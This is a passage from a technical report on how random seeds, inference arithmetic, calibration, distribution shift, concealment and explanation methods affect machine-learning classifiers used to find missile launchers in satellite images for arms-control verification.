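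The fourth step takes a lot of computing. On one of the tasks that Bouthillier and colleagues studied, 100 complete repeats, each with its own hyperparameter search, took 1,070 hours. Reusing the result of a single search cut this to 21 hours, but 100 runs that varied only the starting parameters estimated average performance no better than two complete repeats would. Varying every source of variation except the hyperparameter search took no longer and gave a better estimate, so developers with limited computing time should do that.

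Many researchers use far fewer runs. *Specificity- and Calibration-Aware Breast Ultrasound Segmentation via Entropy-Guided Boundary Supervision* (2026) acknowledges that it uses one seed, so its result is a single sample from the possible outcomes, and recommends at least five seeds. *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection* (2026) divides its images five different ways, because any one division can give an unusually good or bad score. *Multi-task Disentangling Fusion Mamba-CNN for MODIS Spectral-Temporal Unmixing with Endmember Variability Modeling* (2026) reports accuracies between 71.13% and 71.22% across three seeds for a land-cover model trained on satellite images of Alberta.

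That average is very stable, but each of those models was wrong about 29% of the time. Two of them could agree everywhere or disagree on more than half of the area, and it is impossible to tell which from their accuracies alone. Three runs are also too few to measure the spread. The table assumes that the developers measure a standard deviation of 1 percentage point in the detection rate. Its last column gives the chance that all the runs agree on a tile that one run in ten would classify differently.

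| Runs | Range for the true standard deviation (95% confidence) | Chance that the contested tile looks unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 points | 73% |
| 5 | 0.6 to 2.9 points | 59% |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 points | 35% |
| 50 | 0.8 to 1.2 points | 0.5% |

Five runs may be enough to show that a model's average is not a fluke. Finding the contested tiles takes more like 50.

### Ten models and one suspect tile

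Suppose a government trains ten models that differ only in their random seeds, and all ten meet the treaty's requirements for detection and false alarms. On one tile of forest, six models label the tile "launcher" and four label it "no launcher". The government has to decide what to tell its analysts and perhaps, later, its treaty partner.

It can describe the split precisely. Ten models form 45 pairs, of which 24 disagree. Lockfisch and colleagues calculate the agreement on a single image as

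agreement = (6 × 5 + 4 × 3) ÷ (10 × 9) ≈ 0.47

They then rescale the result so that it is 1 when all the models agree and 0 when they split as evenly as possible. An even split of ten models gives 0.44, so the rescaled figure here is (0.47 − 0.44) ÷ (1 − 0.44), or about 0.04 using unrounded values, which is close to the minimum.

The scores behind the votes are also informative. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) includes the prediction range, the gap between the highest and lowest scores that the models give one case. If the ten scores run from 0.45 to 0.55 and the threshold is 0.5, the tile is borderline for every model. If they run from 0.05 to 0.98, some models strongly predict a launcher and others strongly predict none, which suggests that they rely on different features of the image.

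Six votes out of ten suggest that about 60% of retrained models would flag the tile, though with only ten models the true share could be anywhere from 26% to 88%. The government can't honestly report this as a 60% chance of a launcher, because that chance also depends on how common launchers are. Suppose the models split six to four on 5% of launcher tiles and 0.05% of empty ones. Two of the 10,000 daily tiles contain launchers, so the government can expect such a split on about 0.1 launcher tiles and five empty tiles a day. Only about 2% of the tiles with a six-to-four split would then contain a launcher.

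If ten models of similar accuracy, trained on the same images with different random seeds, split six to four on whether a tile contains a launcher, the report should include that split and the range of their scores. It should also include how often test tiles with a similar split turned out to contain a launcher, if there are enough such tiles to tell. The split neither justifies an accusation nor clears the tile, so the sensible response is to take a sharper picture.

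The government should also disclose how many models it trained. If one training run in ten would produce a model that flags a launcher in a certain empty tile, a government that trains ten models has a 65% chance of getting at least one that does (1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65). If it shows its partner only that model, the partner can rerun the training exactly, get the same parameters and confirm the flag, without learning that the other nine models did not flag a launcher. The government can guard against suspicion of such selection by choosing its seeds before it sees the image, or by handing over the results of every run.

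### Reducing the disagreement

The most straightforward way to reduce disagreement between runs is to use a more accurate model, since models that make fewer errors have fewer chances to disagree. Lockfisch and colleagues compared a small and a large version of one network design. On breast ultrasounds, the large version raised average accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 models agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. On X-rays, accuracy and overall agreement barely changed, but about 5% of the images switched between contested and uncontested. A government that updates its classifier may therefore find that a previously uncontested tile has become contested.

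Deterministic software lets developers repeat a run exactly, but it reduced computing speed by roughly 15% in the library that Summers and Dinneen tested. It does not reduce the disagreement between runs that use different seeds. A simpler model can remove that disagreement entirely. Summers and Dinneen found that linear models, which just add up weighted inputs, made identical predictions on every test image whichever starting parameter they altered, because such a model has one best solution and training always reaches it. Predictions began to differ when they added one layer.

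Developers can take advantage of this by running each image through a pre-trained network, keeping its parameters fixed, and training only a simple classifier on its outputs, which are called frozen features. *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection* uses frozen features. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026), a leukaemia study, reports a single run for the classifiers it trained on frozen features because their training is deterministic. The approach may suit a launcher project with few images, but the developers still have to choose among many pre-trained networks, and the one they choose may not have learned to detect the details that distinguish a launcher from a crane.

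Developers can also average the scores of several trained models, called an ensemble. In the photograph experiment by Summers and Dinneen, two single models disagreed on 10.7% of images, two ensembles of five on 4.1%, and two ensembles of 20 on 2.0%. They also built an ensemble from versions of one model saved at different points in a single run, which cut the disagreement to 6.1% without extra training. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (2026) shows theoretically that bagging, or training many models on random resamples of the data and averaging them, can make the predictions of a wide class of methods nearly independent of the seed.

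An ensemble can also abstain when its members disagree. Lockfisch and colleagues used groups of two, five and ten models that answered only when all members agreed, and left the other images to a person. This generally made the answers more consistent and more often correct. In the abdominal scans, for example, the share of consistent answers with one network design rose from 95.9% for single models to 97.5% for groups of ten. The share fell slightly for the breast ultrasounds with two designs, but the study's method gives no credit when a second group abstains, so it probably understates the benefit.

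Analysts must review every tile on which the classifier abstains. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) points out that if a system abstains on every case where competing models disagree, its abstention rate equals the ambiguity. If the models disagreed on 1.2% of the 10,000 daily tiles, as with the blood cells, analysts would review 120 tiles a day. At the 50% rate of the ultrasounds, they would review 5,000, and the classifier would save them only half the work.

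The more serious limitation is that models can agree and still be wrong. In the study by Lockfisch and colleagues, multiple models gave the same wrong diagnosis for some X-rays, so voting could not reveal the mistake. Ten launcher models trained on the same faulty labels can likewise all miss a launcher, so the system would not abstain and no analyst would see the tile. Agreement that a tile is empty is therefore a much weaker reason to ignore it than disagreement is to look at it, especially when the other side is trying to hide something.

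For the same reason, developers should be careful with methods that make models agree. *Learning to be Reproducible* proposes a training objective that reduces the variation between runs, and *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) studies when separately trained models will agree on most inputs. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) tests a procedure that developers apply to two disagreeing models at a time. With ten models, they must also decide which pairs to reconcile, and some schemes choose the pairs at random, which reintroduces randomness. These methods are useful if they make the models more accurate, but if they only make the models agree, analysts can no longer see which tiles they most need to check.

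Marx and colleagues recommend reporting multiplicity in the same way as test error. A government could do this with little effort by publishing the spread of its error rates and the share of contested tiles. It may reasonably withhold the list of contested launcher tiles, because a partner who knows which launchers the models disagree on has learned something about how to hide one.

### Fixing one model

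A government can end the variation between runs by training once and using that model for as long as the treaty lasts. Two analysts who run the fixed model on exactly the same tile should get the same answer, though a new image of the same place may still change it. But that model is one of many the government could have trained, and whether the suspect tile in the forest is flagged depends on which one it kept.

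A government can use test results to rule out bad models but should not expect to find a single best one. Lockfisch and colleagues compared the 50 models in each of their 20 combinations, and by their main statistical test only two of the 1,000 models were distinguishably worse than the best in their group, even though accuracy differed by up to 16% within one group of ultrasound models tested on only 156 images. Models that did well on the validation images often did poorly on the test images, and the model for which the researchers had tuned the settings was no better than the rest. With a more sensitive test, which compares two models image by image, many more models were distinguishably worse than the best, but every group still contained others that could not be distinguished from it.

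Adding a second criterion may not single out one model. Marx and colleagues tried breaking the tie between their rearrest models by choosing the one that treated racial groups most equally, but 102 models were still within 1% of the best on that criterion. For a launcher classifier, performance in snow or on images from a new satellite would be a good second criterion because it indicates how well the classifier will work in use. It would probably narrow the candidates but leave more than one.

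Whether an arbitrary decision is objectionable depends on its consequences. Lockfisch and colleagues cite Creel and Hellman's argument that an isolated arbitrary decision is not wrong in itself, unless the person affected has some other right to a non-arbitrary one, and they think patients do have such a right. A state has little to complain about if its flagged forest tile only gets a second look from a satellite. If the flag leads to a formal accusation, the state can fairly object that an equally accurate model, trained on the same images, would have labelled the tile "no launcher".

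The government can partly answer this objection by keeping all ten models and running each on any tile it intends to raise with the other side. The ten are still an arbitrary selection from all the models it could have trained, but if all ten flag a tile, that result depends much less on which model the government happened to choose.

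## Running a fixed model on new images

A fixed model can still give two different scores for the same image tile, because computers do not always do its arithmetic in the same way. New images also differ from the test images because of snow, a new satellite or a deliberate attempt to hide something. The differences in arithmetic are the smaller problem and easier to fix.

### Rounding and borderline tiles

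The rounding that can make training runs diverge also affects a finished model. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A classifier does millions of additions for every tile, and their order depends on the processor, the software version and the batch size, which is the number of tiles the computer processes together. The same tile might score 0.500001 in one batch and 0.499999 in another. With a threshold of 0.5, the operators would get a flag only in the first case.

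*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, found that when a model gives different results for the same input, the main cause is a change in batch size. Engineers often blame graphics processors for finishing parallel work in a random order. The company repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got the same result to the last digit every time. The result changed when the batch size did, because the software then split up the sums differently. If a launcher classifier screens 10,000 tiles a day in batches of 64, the last batch has only 16 tiles, and those could get slightly different scores than they would have in a full batch.

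Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, measured how much a fixed classifier's output changes with the settings it runs under, although their classifiers sorted texts, not images. They trained 180 models and ran each one on the same texts under many different settings. When the settings stayed the same, the scores matched to the last digit. Changing only the batch size changed no labels as long as the computer used 32 bits for each number. With a faster 16-bit format, probabilities moved by up to 56.7 percentage points, and labels changed mainly where the top two categories were nearly tied.

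Another setting, the amount of padding, had more effect. Software usually pads short texts with filler so that all texts in a batch have the same length, and changing the amount of filler changed about 10% of the labels, including some with high scores. In the affected models, the filler shifted the real words to new positions, so the model received a different input. For images, the nearest equivalent is probably the software that crops, resizes and sharpens a tile before the model processes it. Two offices with the same model and photograph could get different results because they resized the photograph differently, and more exact arithmetic would not prevent this.

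Rounding can change a tile's label only if its score is close to the threshold. Suppose 100 of the day's 10,000 tiles score between 0.4 and 0.6, spread evenly. If rounding moves scores by at most 0.0001, it can change about one label every ten days. If a less precise number format moves them by as much as 0.05, it could change up to 50 labels a day.

Researchers can also construct borderline images. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, altered medical images slightly until a model gave the right answer on one processor and a wrong one when several processors shared the work. With ResNet-18, a common image classifier, they succeeded on 21–27% of images. Because they searched for these failures, the figures do not measure how often ordinary images would fail. When they ran the few most sensitive layers in a more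 precise number format, their success rate with ResNet-18 on two processors fell to zero.

### Models that write their answers

Instead of training a classifier, a government could use a vision-language model, which takes an image and a written question and writes a reply. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next word or part of a word, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 60% when an analyst asks whether a tile contains a launcher, it will reply "yes" about six times in ten. Repeating the question provides no independent evidence about the tile, because every reply comes from the same probabilities, which the operators could have recorded directly.

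Operators can set the "temperature", which controls how random the draw is, to zero. The software then always picks the most probable word, so the reply in this example is "yes" every time, even though the model gave "no" a probability of up to 40%.

In practice, replies vary even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab sent a large language model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different replies. All of them matched for the first 102 words or word parts, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The company then rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the calculations, and all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test, the rewritten software took 42 seconds to do a job that took the standard software 26 seconds.

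*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a fixed random seed makes only the random draws repeatable. Operators also need arithmetic whose results do not depend on the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding this option to SGLang, a program for running language models. Yuan et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, propose storing a model's parameters in 16 bits to save memory but doing all calculations in 32 bits. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) looks at further training that widens the gap between a model's top two options, so that a last-digit difference is less likely to reverse their order.

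Operators who take none of these steps may see a lot of variation. Wang and colleagues gave one language model the same medical questions on one processor and then on two. The outputs differed for 25% of the 14,369 questions in one collection and for 46% of the 16,407 in another, though some may have differed only in wording. A treaty body would do better to ask the model for one word from a fixed list and record that word's probability, because in a long reply one changed word alters the probabilities of all the words after it.

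### Vision-language models on satellite images

*RRS-10K* (Lai, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 43 vision-language models on 10,738 satellite images of military sites in 24 countries. Most questions had four possible answers, so guessing would get about a quarter of those right. Gemini-3-Flash had the highest average, 71%, and GPT-5.4 averaged 64%. The models did best on questions about the scene as a whole. Gemini-3-Flash picked the right subtype of site, such as a particular kind of radar station, 88% of the time. They did worse at counting objects, where the best score was 64%, and at marking an object's position, where the best was 50% and most models scored close to zero.

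The question closest to the launcher search was whether a particular object was present in the image. The best score, 87%, came from a small model that averaged 36% across all the tasks, so a high score on this question may be weak evidence that a model can recognise military equipment. The results also appear to contain a copying error, because each of the five proprietary models has an area-calculation score equal to its overall average to two decimal places. GPT-5.4 drafted many of the answers that people then corrected, which may have affected its own score. Developers have released stronger models since, so these results are a better guide to which tasks are hard than to the best current performance.

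Counting gets harder as the image gets larger. In an example from *GeoScope* (2026), the model Qwen3-VL-8B counted 10 small vehicles in a view that contained 33. With small, magnified views, it counted up to 160 objects to within 21%. With large views at their original resolution, it undercounted at every number of objects. Cutting the image into tiles therefore helps, but errors of up to 21% are too large for checking a treaty limit, since ten launchers over a limit of 190 is an excess of only about 5%.

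Specialised training can make a large difference. *MilChat* (2025) describes a small vision-language model trained on expert-checked images of missile launch sites. The model found over 80% of the launch sites in its test, and 98% of its flags were correct, while general models struggled with the same kind of image. The 98% figure depends on how common launch sites were in the test. If half the test images contained one, the model's false alarm rate was about 1.6%. At that rate, it would raise about 160 false flags a day on the 10,000 tiles in the launcher example, and only about 1% of its flags would be correct.

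### Snow, sun and new sensors

A stationary launcher can look very different from one image to the next. If it is 4 metres high, it casts a 2.3-metre shadow when the sun is 60 degrees above the horizon and a 15-metre shadow, almost as long as the launcher itself, when the sun is at 15 degrees. *A comprehensive and trustworthy benchmark of AI methods for change detection* (2026) lists sun angle, vegetation and soil moisture among the difficulties for software that compares images of one place over time. Slanted views are another difficulty, because they show the side walls of buildings and make them seem to lean.

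*Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) measures the effect of weather alone by running standard drone detectors on the same scenes rendered in clear weather and in snow or fog. The share of drones missed rose by 15.8 percentage points in snow and 12.7 in fog, while the share of detections that were false hardly changed. Because the targets were drones, the exact figures do not carry over to launchers in satellite images.

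That pattern is dangerous for a monitoring system because the failure has no visible symptom. If a launcher classifier lost as much in snow, its detection rate would drop from 95% to about 79%, with no surge of false flags to warn its operators. SCSP says computer vision can already track launchers and other objects over time, but a government would have to test that claim separately in winter, after a change of satellite, and at a base whose owner has rebuilt it.

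Software can warn the operators that new images differ from the training images. It compares a recent group of images, called a window, with a reference set and raises an alarm if a statistical test finds a difference. The new images don't need labels. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) tested two such packages on a switch from one image collection to another. Both generally detected the switch more often with larger windows, but larger windows take longer to fill.

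A system that screens 10,000 tiles a day would fill its windows quickly, but the test compares whole groups of images. The alarm should go off when snow changes most of the day's tiles, but it almost certainly will not when new netting over two launchers changes only two. Operators will also get alarms for harmless changes, such as autumn leaves that don't reduce the classifier's accuracy.

### What a score of 0.99 means

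A score of 0.99 means a 99% chance of a launcher only if the scores are well calibrated, so that about 99% of the tiles that score 0.99 contain one. Developers can check this by sorting their test tiles into bands by score and counting the launchers in each band. The table shows invented results for a test with 500 launcher tiles and 500 empty ones. The last column gives the shares recalculated for the launcher example, in which two of every 10,000 tiles contain a launcher.

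| Score | Test tiles | Average score | Share with a launcher in the test | Share with a launcher in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 470 | 0.02 | 3% | 0.0006% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 30 | 0.30 | 40% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 40 | 0.75 | 60% | 0.03% |
| Above 0.9 | 460 | 0.99 | 98% | 0.9% |

In the test, the scores are about right at the two extremes but too high between 0.5 and 0.9, where the average score is 0.75 but only 60% of the tiles contain a launcher. Developers can correct this by rescaling the scores on a separate set of labelled images. The usual methods don't change how the tiles rank by score, so the rescaled classifier is no better at telling launchers from cranes.

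The base rate matters far more. The classifier scores 90% of launcher tiles and 2% of empty ones above 0.9. On an ordinary day, that is 1.8 launcher tiles and about 200 empty ones, so a tile scoring above 0.9 has less than a 1% chance of containing a launcher, compared with 98% in the test. Developers can correct for this with Bayes' rule, as with the flags earlier, but they have to assume that launcher tiles and empty tiles each score the same way in use as in the test.

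Calibration also depends on the computer. Kasa and colleagues found that scores could shift a lot while the labels stayed the same, so a government should check calibration on the machines and in the number format it will use.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction lets a government choose an error rate without treating the score as a probability. For each tile, the system returns a set of categories instead of a single label. The set can be "launcher", "no launcher" or both, and "both" means the system cannot rule out either one.

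To limit missed launchers to 5%, the developers take some labelled launcher images that they did not use in training and rank them by score. They then find a cutoff:

k = 0.05 × (n + 1), rounded down

where n is the number of launcher images, and the cutoff is the k-th lowest score among them. With 59 images, k is 3. Suppose the third-lowest score is 0.08. The system then keeps "launcher" in the set for every new tile that scores 0.08 or more.

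If a new launcher is just like the 59, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 60 places in the ranking, so it has a 3 in 60 (5%) chance of falling below the third-lowest. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor or badly calibrated, although a poor model will return "both" more often.

The developers can do the same for empty tiles. With 9,999 of them and a 0.1% limit on false alarms, they use the tenth-highest score, say 0.85, and drop "no launcher" from the set for any tile that scores higher. Tiles that score below 0.08 are then labeled "no launcher", those above 0.85 are labeled "launcher", and those in between are labeled "both" and have to be examined by analysts.

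The developers must set the two cutoffs separately. If they pooled all the tiles and required only that 95% of answers be right, a system that always returned "no launcher" would pass. They also need at least 19 launcher images for a 5% limit, since k is zero with fewer. The 5% is an average over all the sets of images they might have collected. Even if their 59 images are independent, they have about a 6% chance of getting a cutoff that detects fewer than 90% of launchers.

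The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. If the calibration images all date from summer, images taken in snow violate this assumption. The government can restore the guarantee by collecting launcher images in snow and setting a new cutoff.

### When the other party chooses the images

A party that hides its launchers breaks the assumption in a way much harder to repair. The calibration launchers are those that the monitoring state found or the owner displayed. The owner tries to make hidden launchers look different from these, and the monitoring state has no labelled images of them with which to set a new cutoff.

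Suppose the classifier misses every launcher in dense forest and detects all the others, which gives it a 95% detection rate in the calibration mix of conditions. If a state spread 20 undeclared launchers across the same mix, the classifier would miss one on average. If the state parked all 20 in dense forest, the classifier would miss them all, even though the developers had calculated the 95% correctly.

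Decoys invalidate the limit on false alarms in the same way. A false alarm rate of 0.1% on ordinary empty ground allows for about ten false alarms a day. If the other party puts out 50 decoys that score like launchers, analysts will get about 60.

Jingjie He (2026), in *The emerging AI battlespace*, describes arms control monitoring as a game between a hider and a seeker and divides attacks on AI analysis of satellite images into four types. Evasion means changing how something looks, sometimes in ways people would not notice, so that a trained model misclassifies it. Poisoning means tampering with the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. The other two aim to recover secret training images and to copy a model by sending it many inputs and studying its outputs. These two matter most if a government lets a treaty partner run images through its model.

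Jingjie He thinks that decoys could in theory raise enough false alarms to overwhelm a monitoring system, particularly one that tracks moving objects, and that camouflage against satellite analysis needs much more study. Concern about the threat therefore exceeds the evidence for it. But a state can hide something from a model without knowing anything about the model. The inflatable domes over China's silos, for example, were an ordinary way to hide construction from anyone looking down.

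The article recommends a five-part defence: strict control over the quality of data and models and who can access them, more robust models, better monitoring of systems in use, shared knowledge of threats, and risk management that can adapt. Controlling the data is the main protection against poisoning. A government can record where each training image came from, prefer images from its own satellites, and check whether removing one supplier's images changes the classifier's results. Better monitoring requires operators to follow a daily routine.

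### An operating procedure

Each routine check catches some faults and misses others, so the operators need several.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Record every version of the system | Updates that nobody reported | Changes in the world |
| Keep every input image and score | Whether a result changed because of the image or the system | Results that were wrong from the start |
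| Run the same reference tiles every day | Faulty updates and altered arithmetic | Snow, new sensors and concealment |
| Compare new images with the training images | Broad changes in season or sensor | Changes to a few tiles |
| Re-test on newly photographed launchers | A drop in detection rate | Concealment that those launchers don't have |
| Examine random tiles that the system did not flag | Launchers that the system misses consistently | Most launchers, for a long time |

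Besides the model's parameters, the version record should include the software, the processor, the number format, the batch size, the threshold and the program that prepares the tiles. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) describes earlier work by Schlögl and colleagues, who found that combinations of hardware and software fall into groups whose members give identical outputs, byte for byte. The operators can replace a computer with another from the same group but should treat any other replacement as a new version. Because outputs differ between groups, outsiders can use them to work out what hardware produced them, and a government should consider this before it sends raw scores to a treaty partner.

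The reference tiles should include borderline cases, because rounding changes the label only in those cases. The operators should also compare the full scores with the stored ones, since a faulty update can alter scores without changing any labels. If the arithmetic is repeatable, any difference means the system has changed. Otherwise, the operators need to know how much the scores normally vary before they can recognise an abnormal difference.

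Events that should trigger a re-test include a software update, images from a new satellite, the first snow of the year, an alarm from the shift detector, a new type of launcher, and construction at a base. A change in the number of flags is a poor trigger, for the same reason that it cannot be used to detect cheating. If snow cut the detection rate from 95% to 79% while two launchers were present, the system would raise only about 0.3 fewer flags a day.

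The operators therefore have to re-test on launchers whose positions they know, such as declared ones parked in the open that week. A small test can reveal a large drop in the detection rate. Suppose they photograph 20 launchers and investigate if the classifier misses three or more. If the detection rate is still 95%, they will investigate needlessly about 8% of the time. If it has fallen to 79%, they will investigate about 82% of the time. Detecting a drop to 90% would take a much larger test.

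Random checks of unflagged tiles are slow. If one launcher sits among 9,900 unflagged tiles, analysts who examine 100 of them at random each day have a 1% chance of finding it on any one day, and about a 63% chance within 100 days if it stays there. These checks are still worth doing because they are the only ones in the table that could find a launcher concealed in a way nobody had thought to test.

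When a re-test fails, the operators can lower the threshold or retrain the model, then run the corrected system on all images stored since the last successful test. They may find launchers that the classifier missed, and they will know which earlier flags the corrected system still raises.

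## Explaining why the model flagged an image

Suppose the launcher classifier passes its daily checks and gives a forest tile a score of 0.93. The operators can reproduce that score exactly and still not know what in the tile produced it. Someone who asks why the model flagged the tile may want to know what evidence there is of a launcher in the forest, or which features of the image raised the score. Answering one question may not help answer the other, because a classifier can flag a real launcher based on image features that have nothing to do with it.

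### Who needs an explanation

An analyst reviewing a flagged image needs to know where to look and whether the flag is worth another satellite picture. A marked position may be enough. A government considering accusing its treaty partner needs to know whether the classifier relied on the vehicle or on something that tends to appear near launchers, such as a fence. The accused state needs a claim specific enough to dispute. If the claim is that the vehicle is 20 metres long and has eight axles, the state can show inspectors an eight-axle crane, but it cannot rebut a score of 0.93 on its own. Third countries usually have neither the model nor the original image, so they need something they can check without trusting the accuser.

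Marijan (2025) found in *Through a Glass, Darkly* that transparency in military AI usually means what an armed force's own operators can know about a system. It is unclear how far governments would extend that transparency even to allies, partly because of secrecy. Most explanation methods likewise serve the developers and analysts who hold the model, and help the accused state least.

Giving these people the model's parameters would not help any of them. ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, has about 11.7 million parameters. Reading them at one per second would take 135 days and still not give a readable reason for the flag. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, states that machine learning finds correlations and cannot by itself provide a causal explanation. That limit applies to what the model can explain about the forest,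 but developers can test what causes the model's own output. They can remove the fence from the image and run the model again to find out whether the fence caused the flag.

### Measurements a person can check

The most useful explanation for the accused state may be a comparison of the flagged vehicle with known launchers, made without the classifier. An analyst can measure the vehicle's length and width and count its axles, and anyone with the image can repeat the work. At a resolution of 50 centimetres, an error of one pixel at each end of a 20-metre truck changes the measured length by at most a metre. This is accurate enough to rule out a 12-metre fuel truck but not a 20.5-metre crane. Axles are harder to count because the truck's body hides them from directly above.

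Measuring a vehicle provides evidence about the vehicle but does not explain the classifier's score. The classifier may have responded to a fence in the image even though the truck really is 20 metres long. This hardly matters to an accusation, because the measurement does not depend on the classifier, but it matters a great deal to a government that relies on the same classifier elsewhere. Developers can avoid the problem by basing flags on measurements. Software outlines and measures each vehicle, then applies a written rule to determine whether to flag the tile. Anyone can read the rule, but the software that draws the outlines is usually a neural network, and a bad outline gives a wrong length.

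People can check a measurement even when they cannot see what it measures. Inspectors told the SS-20 missile from the SS-25 by measuring neutrons, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that affected the score most. The gradient method calculates how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Occlusion covers one patch of the tile at a time and records how far the score falls:

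importance of a patch = score for the original tile − score with the patch covered

A network's last image-processing layer produces coarse maps, each of which responds to some pattern. GradCAM weights each map by how strongly it raises the model's score, adds the weighted maps together and keeps only the positive values.

Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, examined five explanation methods on three collections of satellite images showing land cover. In one image, covering part of a field with a black rectangle raised the classifier's score for farmland from 0.90 to 0.99, so occlusion would count that part of the field as evidence against farmland. The training images contain nothing like a black rectangle, and the model's scores for images with one are unreliable. In a search for launchers, a classifier might also treat a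 black patch as a deep shadow. For some sensors, a value of zero has no physical meaning.

GradCAM has trouble with several objects in one image because it gives each internal map a single weight for the whole tile. Klotz and colleagues cite a scene with five aeroplanes in which it marked only one, which would be useless to an inspector checking a count of bombers. Occlusion can also fail on this scene. If the label is "aircraft present", covering any one aeroplane leaves four others that keep the score high, so none of the five appears important.

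Even so, maps have exposed real faults. *PAHD* (2024) describes a radar image of a BTR-70, a Soviet-designed armoured personnel carrier, that a classifier confidently labelled as a BMP-2, an infantry fighting vehicle. The map showed that the pixels with the most influence on this label were scattered over the background. When the classifier was right, it relied mainly on the vehicle and the shape of its radar shadow. The map would have given an analyst good reason to doubt the label.

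*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) reports that networks trained to recognise military vehicles in radar images identified the vehicle type more often than chance even from patches of ground that contain no vehicle. The networks had learned an accidental correlation between vehicle types and the texture and brightness of the backgrounds in the data. Developers of a launcher classifier can easily run the same check by cutting the launchers out of their images and testing the classifier on what remains.

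It is hard to judge the quality of an explanation map because nobody has the correct explanation to compare it with. According to an earlier review cited by Klotz and colleagues, only 16 of about 200 remote-sensing publications measured explanation quality numerically. Most of the rest relied on people looking at the maps.

The numerical measures have faults too. Klotz and colleagues scored maps made of random numbers as a control. One measure is the share of the most important pixels that lie on the labeled object. On the largest image collection, the random maps scored 0.47 and the real methods between 0.48 and 0.50. On a measure of how stable the maps are when the image changes slightly, the random maps beat every real method in two of the three collections. Measures of position fail mainly when one type of land cover fills most of the image. They should therefore work better for a small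 launcher, but developers would have to confirm this on images of launchers.

### Testing whether a map depends on the model

A map can look convincing and have almost nothing to do with what the classifier learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took a network trained on a large collection of photographs and erased what it had learned by replacing its parameters with random numbers, working back from the last layer in 17 steps. When they redrew the maps, those from the gradient method and GradCAM changed. Maps from Guided BackProp, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values, and from Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided BackProp with GradCAM, barely changed.

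"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes a test of networks trained on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. For a handwritten zero, the Guided BackProp map still highlighted most of the digit, although the network had not learned to recognise zeros.

Some of these maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model. A truck on bare ground has sharp edges, so such a map could outline the truck whatever the classifier had learned. People may not notice the problem by looking at the map. With Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, people could still make out the bird in a photograph after several rounds of randomising. But the signs, which show whether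 each pixel raises or lowers the score, almost immediately became unrelated to those in the original map.

Later work supports the warning but finds limits in the tests. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the methods as fully passing. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) notes that the results depend on how researchers randomise the parameters, and *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) cites a finding that they also depend on the data. A government can therefore use the randomisation test to reject a method for its own launcher classifier, but a pass does not prove that the maps are right. Finding out whether analysts make better decisions when they see a map takes separate experiments with people.

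### Shapley values

Shapley values divide the credit for a score among the features of an image. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Features join one at a time, in every possible order, and each feature's credit is the average change in the score when it joins:

credit of feature i = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

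Here n is the number of features, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the model's output when the features in S come from the flagged tile and the rest come from a background image. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

Suppose a simple classifier outputs 1 ("launcher") if a tile contains both a long vehicle and a fence, and 0 otherwise. The flagged tile has both. How much credit an attribution method gives each feature depends on which background image it uses to replace the features it removes.

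| Features taken from the flagged tile | Output, empty background | Output, background with a long vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Vehicle only | 0 | 0 |
| Fence only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Credit for the vehicle** | **½** | **0** |
| **Credit for the fence** | **½** | **1** |

Two features can be added in two orders. Against the empty background, whichever feature is added second changes the output from 0 to 1, so each gets ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½. If the background already contains a long vehicle, adding the fence changes the output from 0 to 1 in both orders, so the fence gets all the credit and the vehicle gets none.

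Both results are correct, but they compare the tile with different baselines. Splitting the credit equally between the truck and the fence explains why the model flags this tile but not empty ground, while giving the fence full credit explains why it flags this tile but not a truck parked in the open. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) makes the same point about neural networks in general, that a relevant feature can become less relevant or even irrelevant under another baseline.

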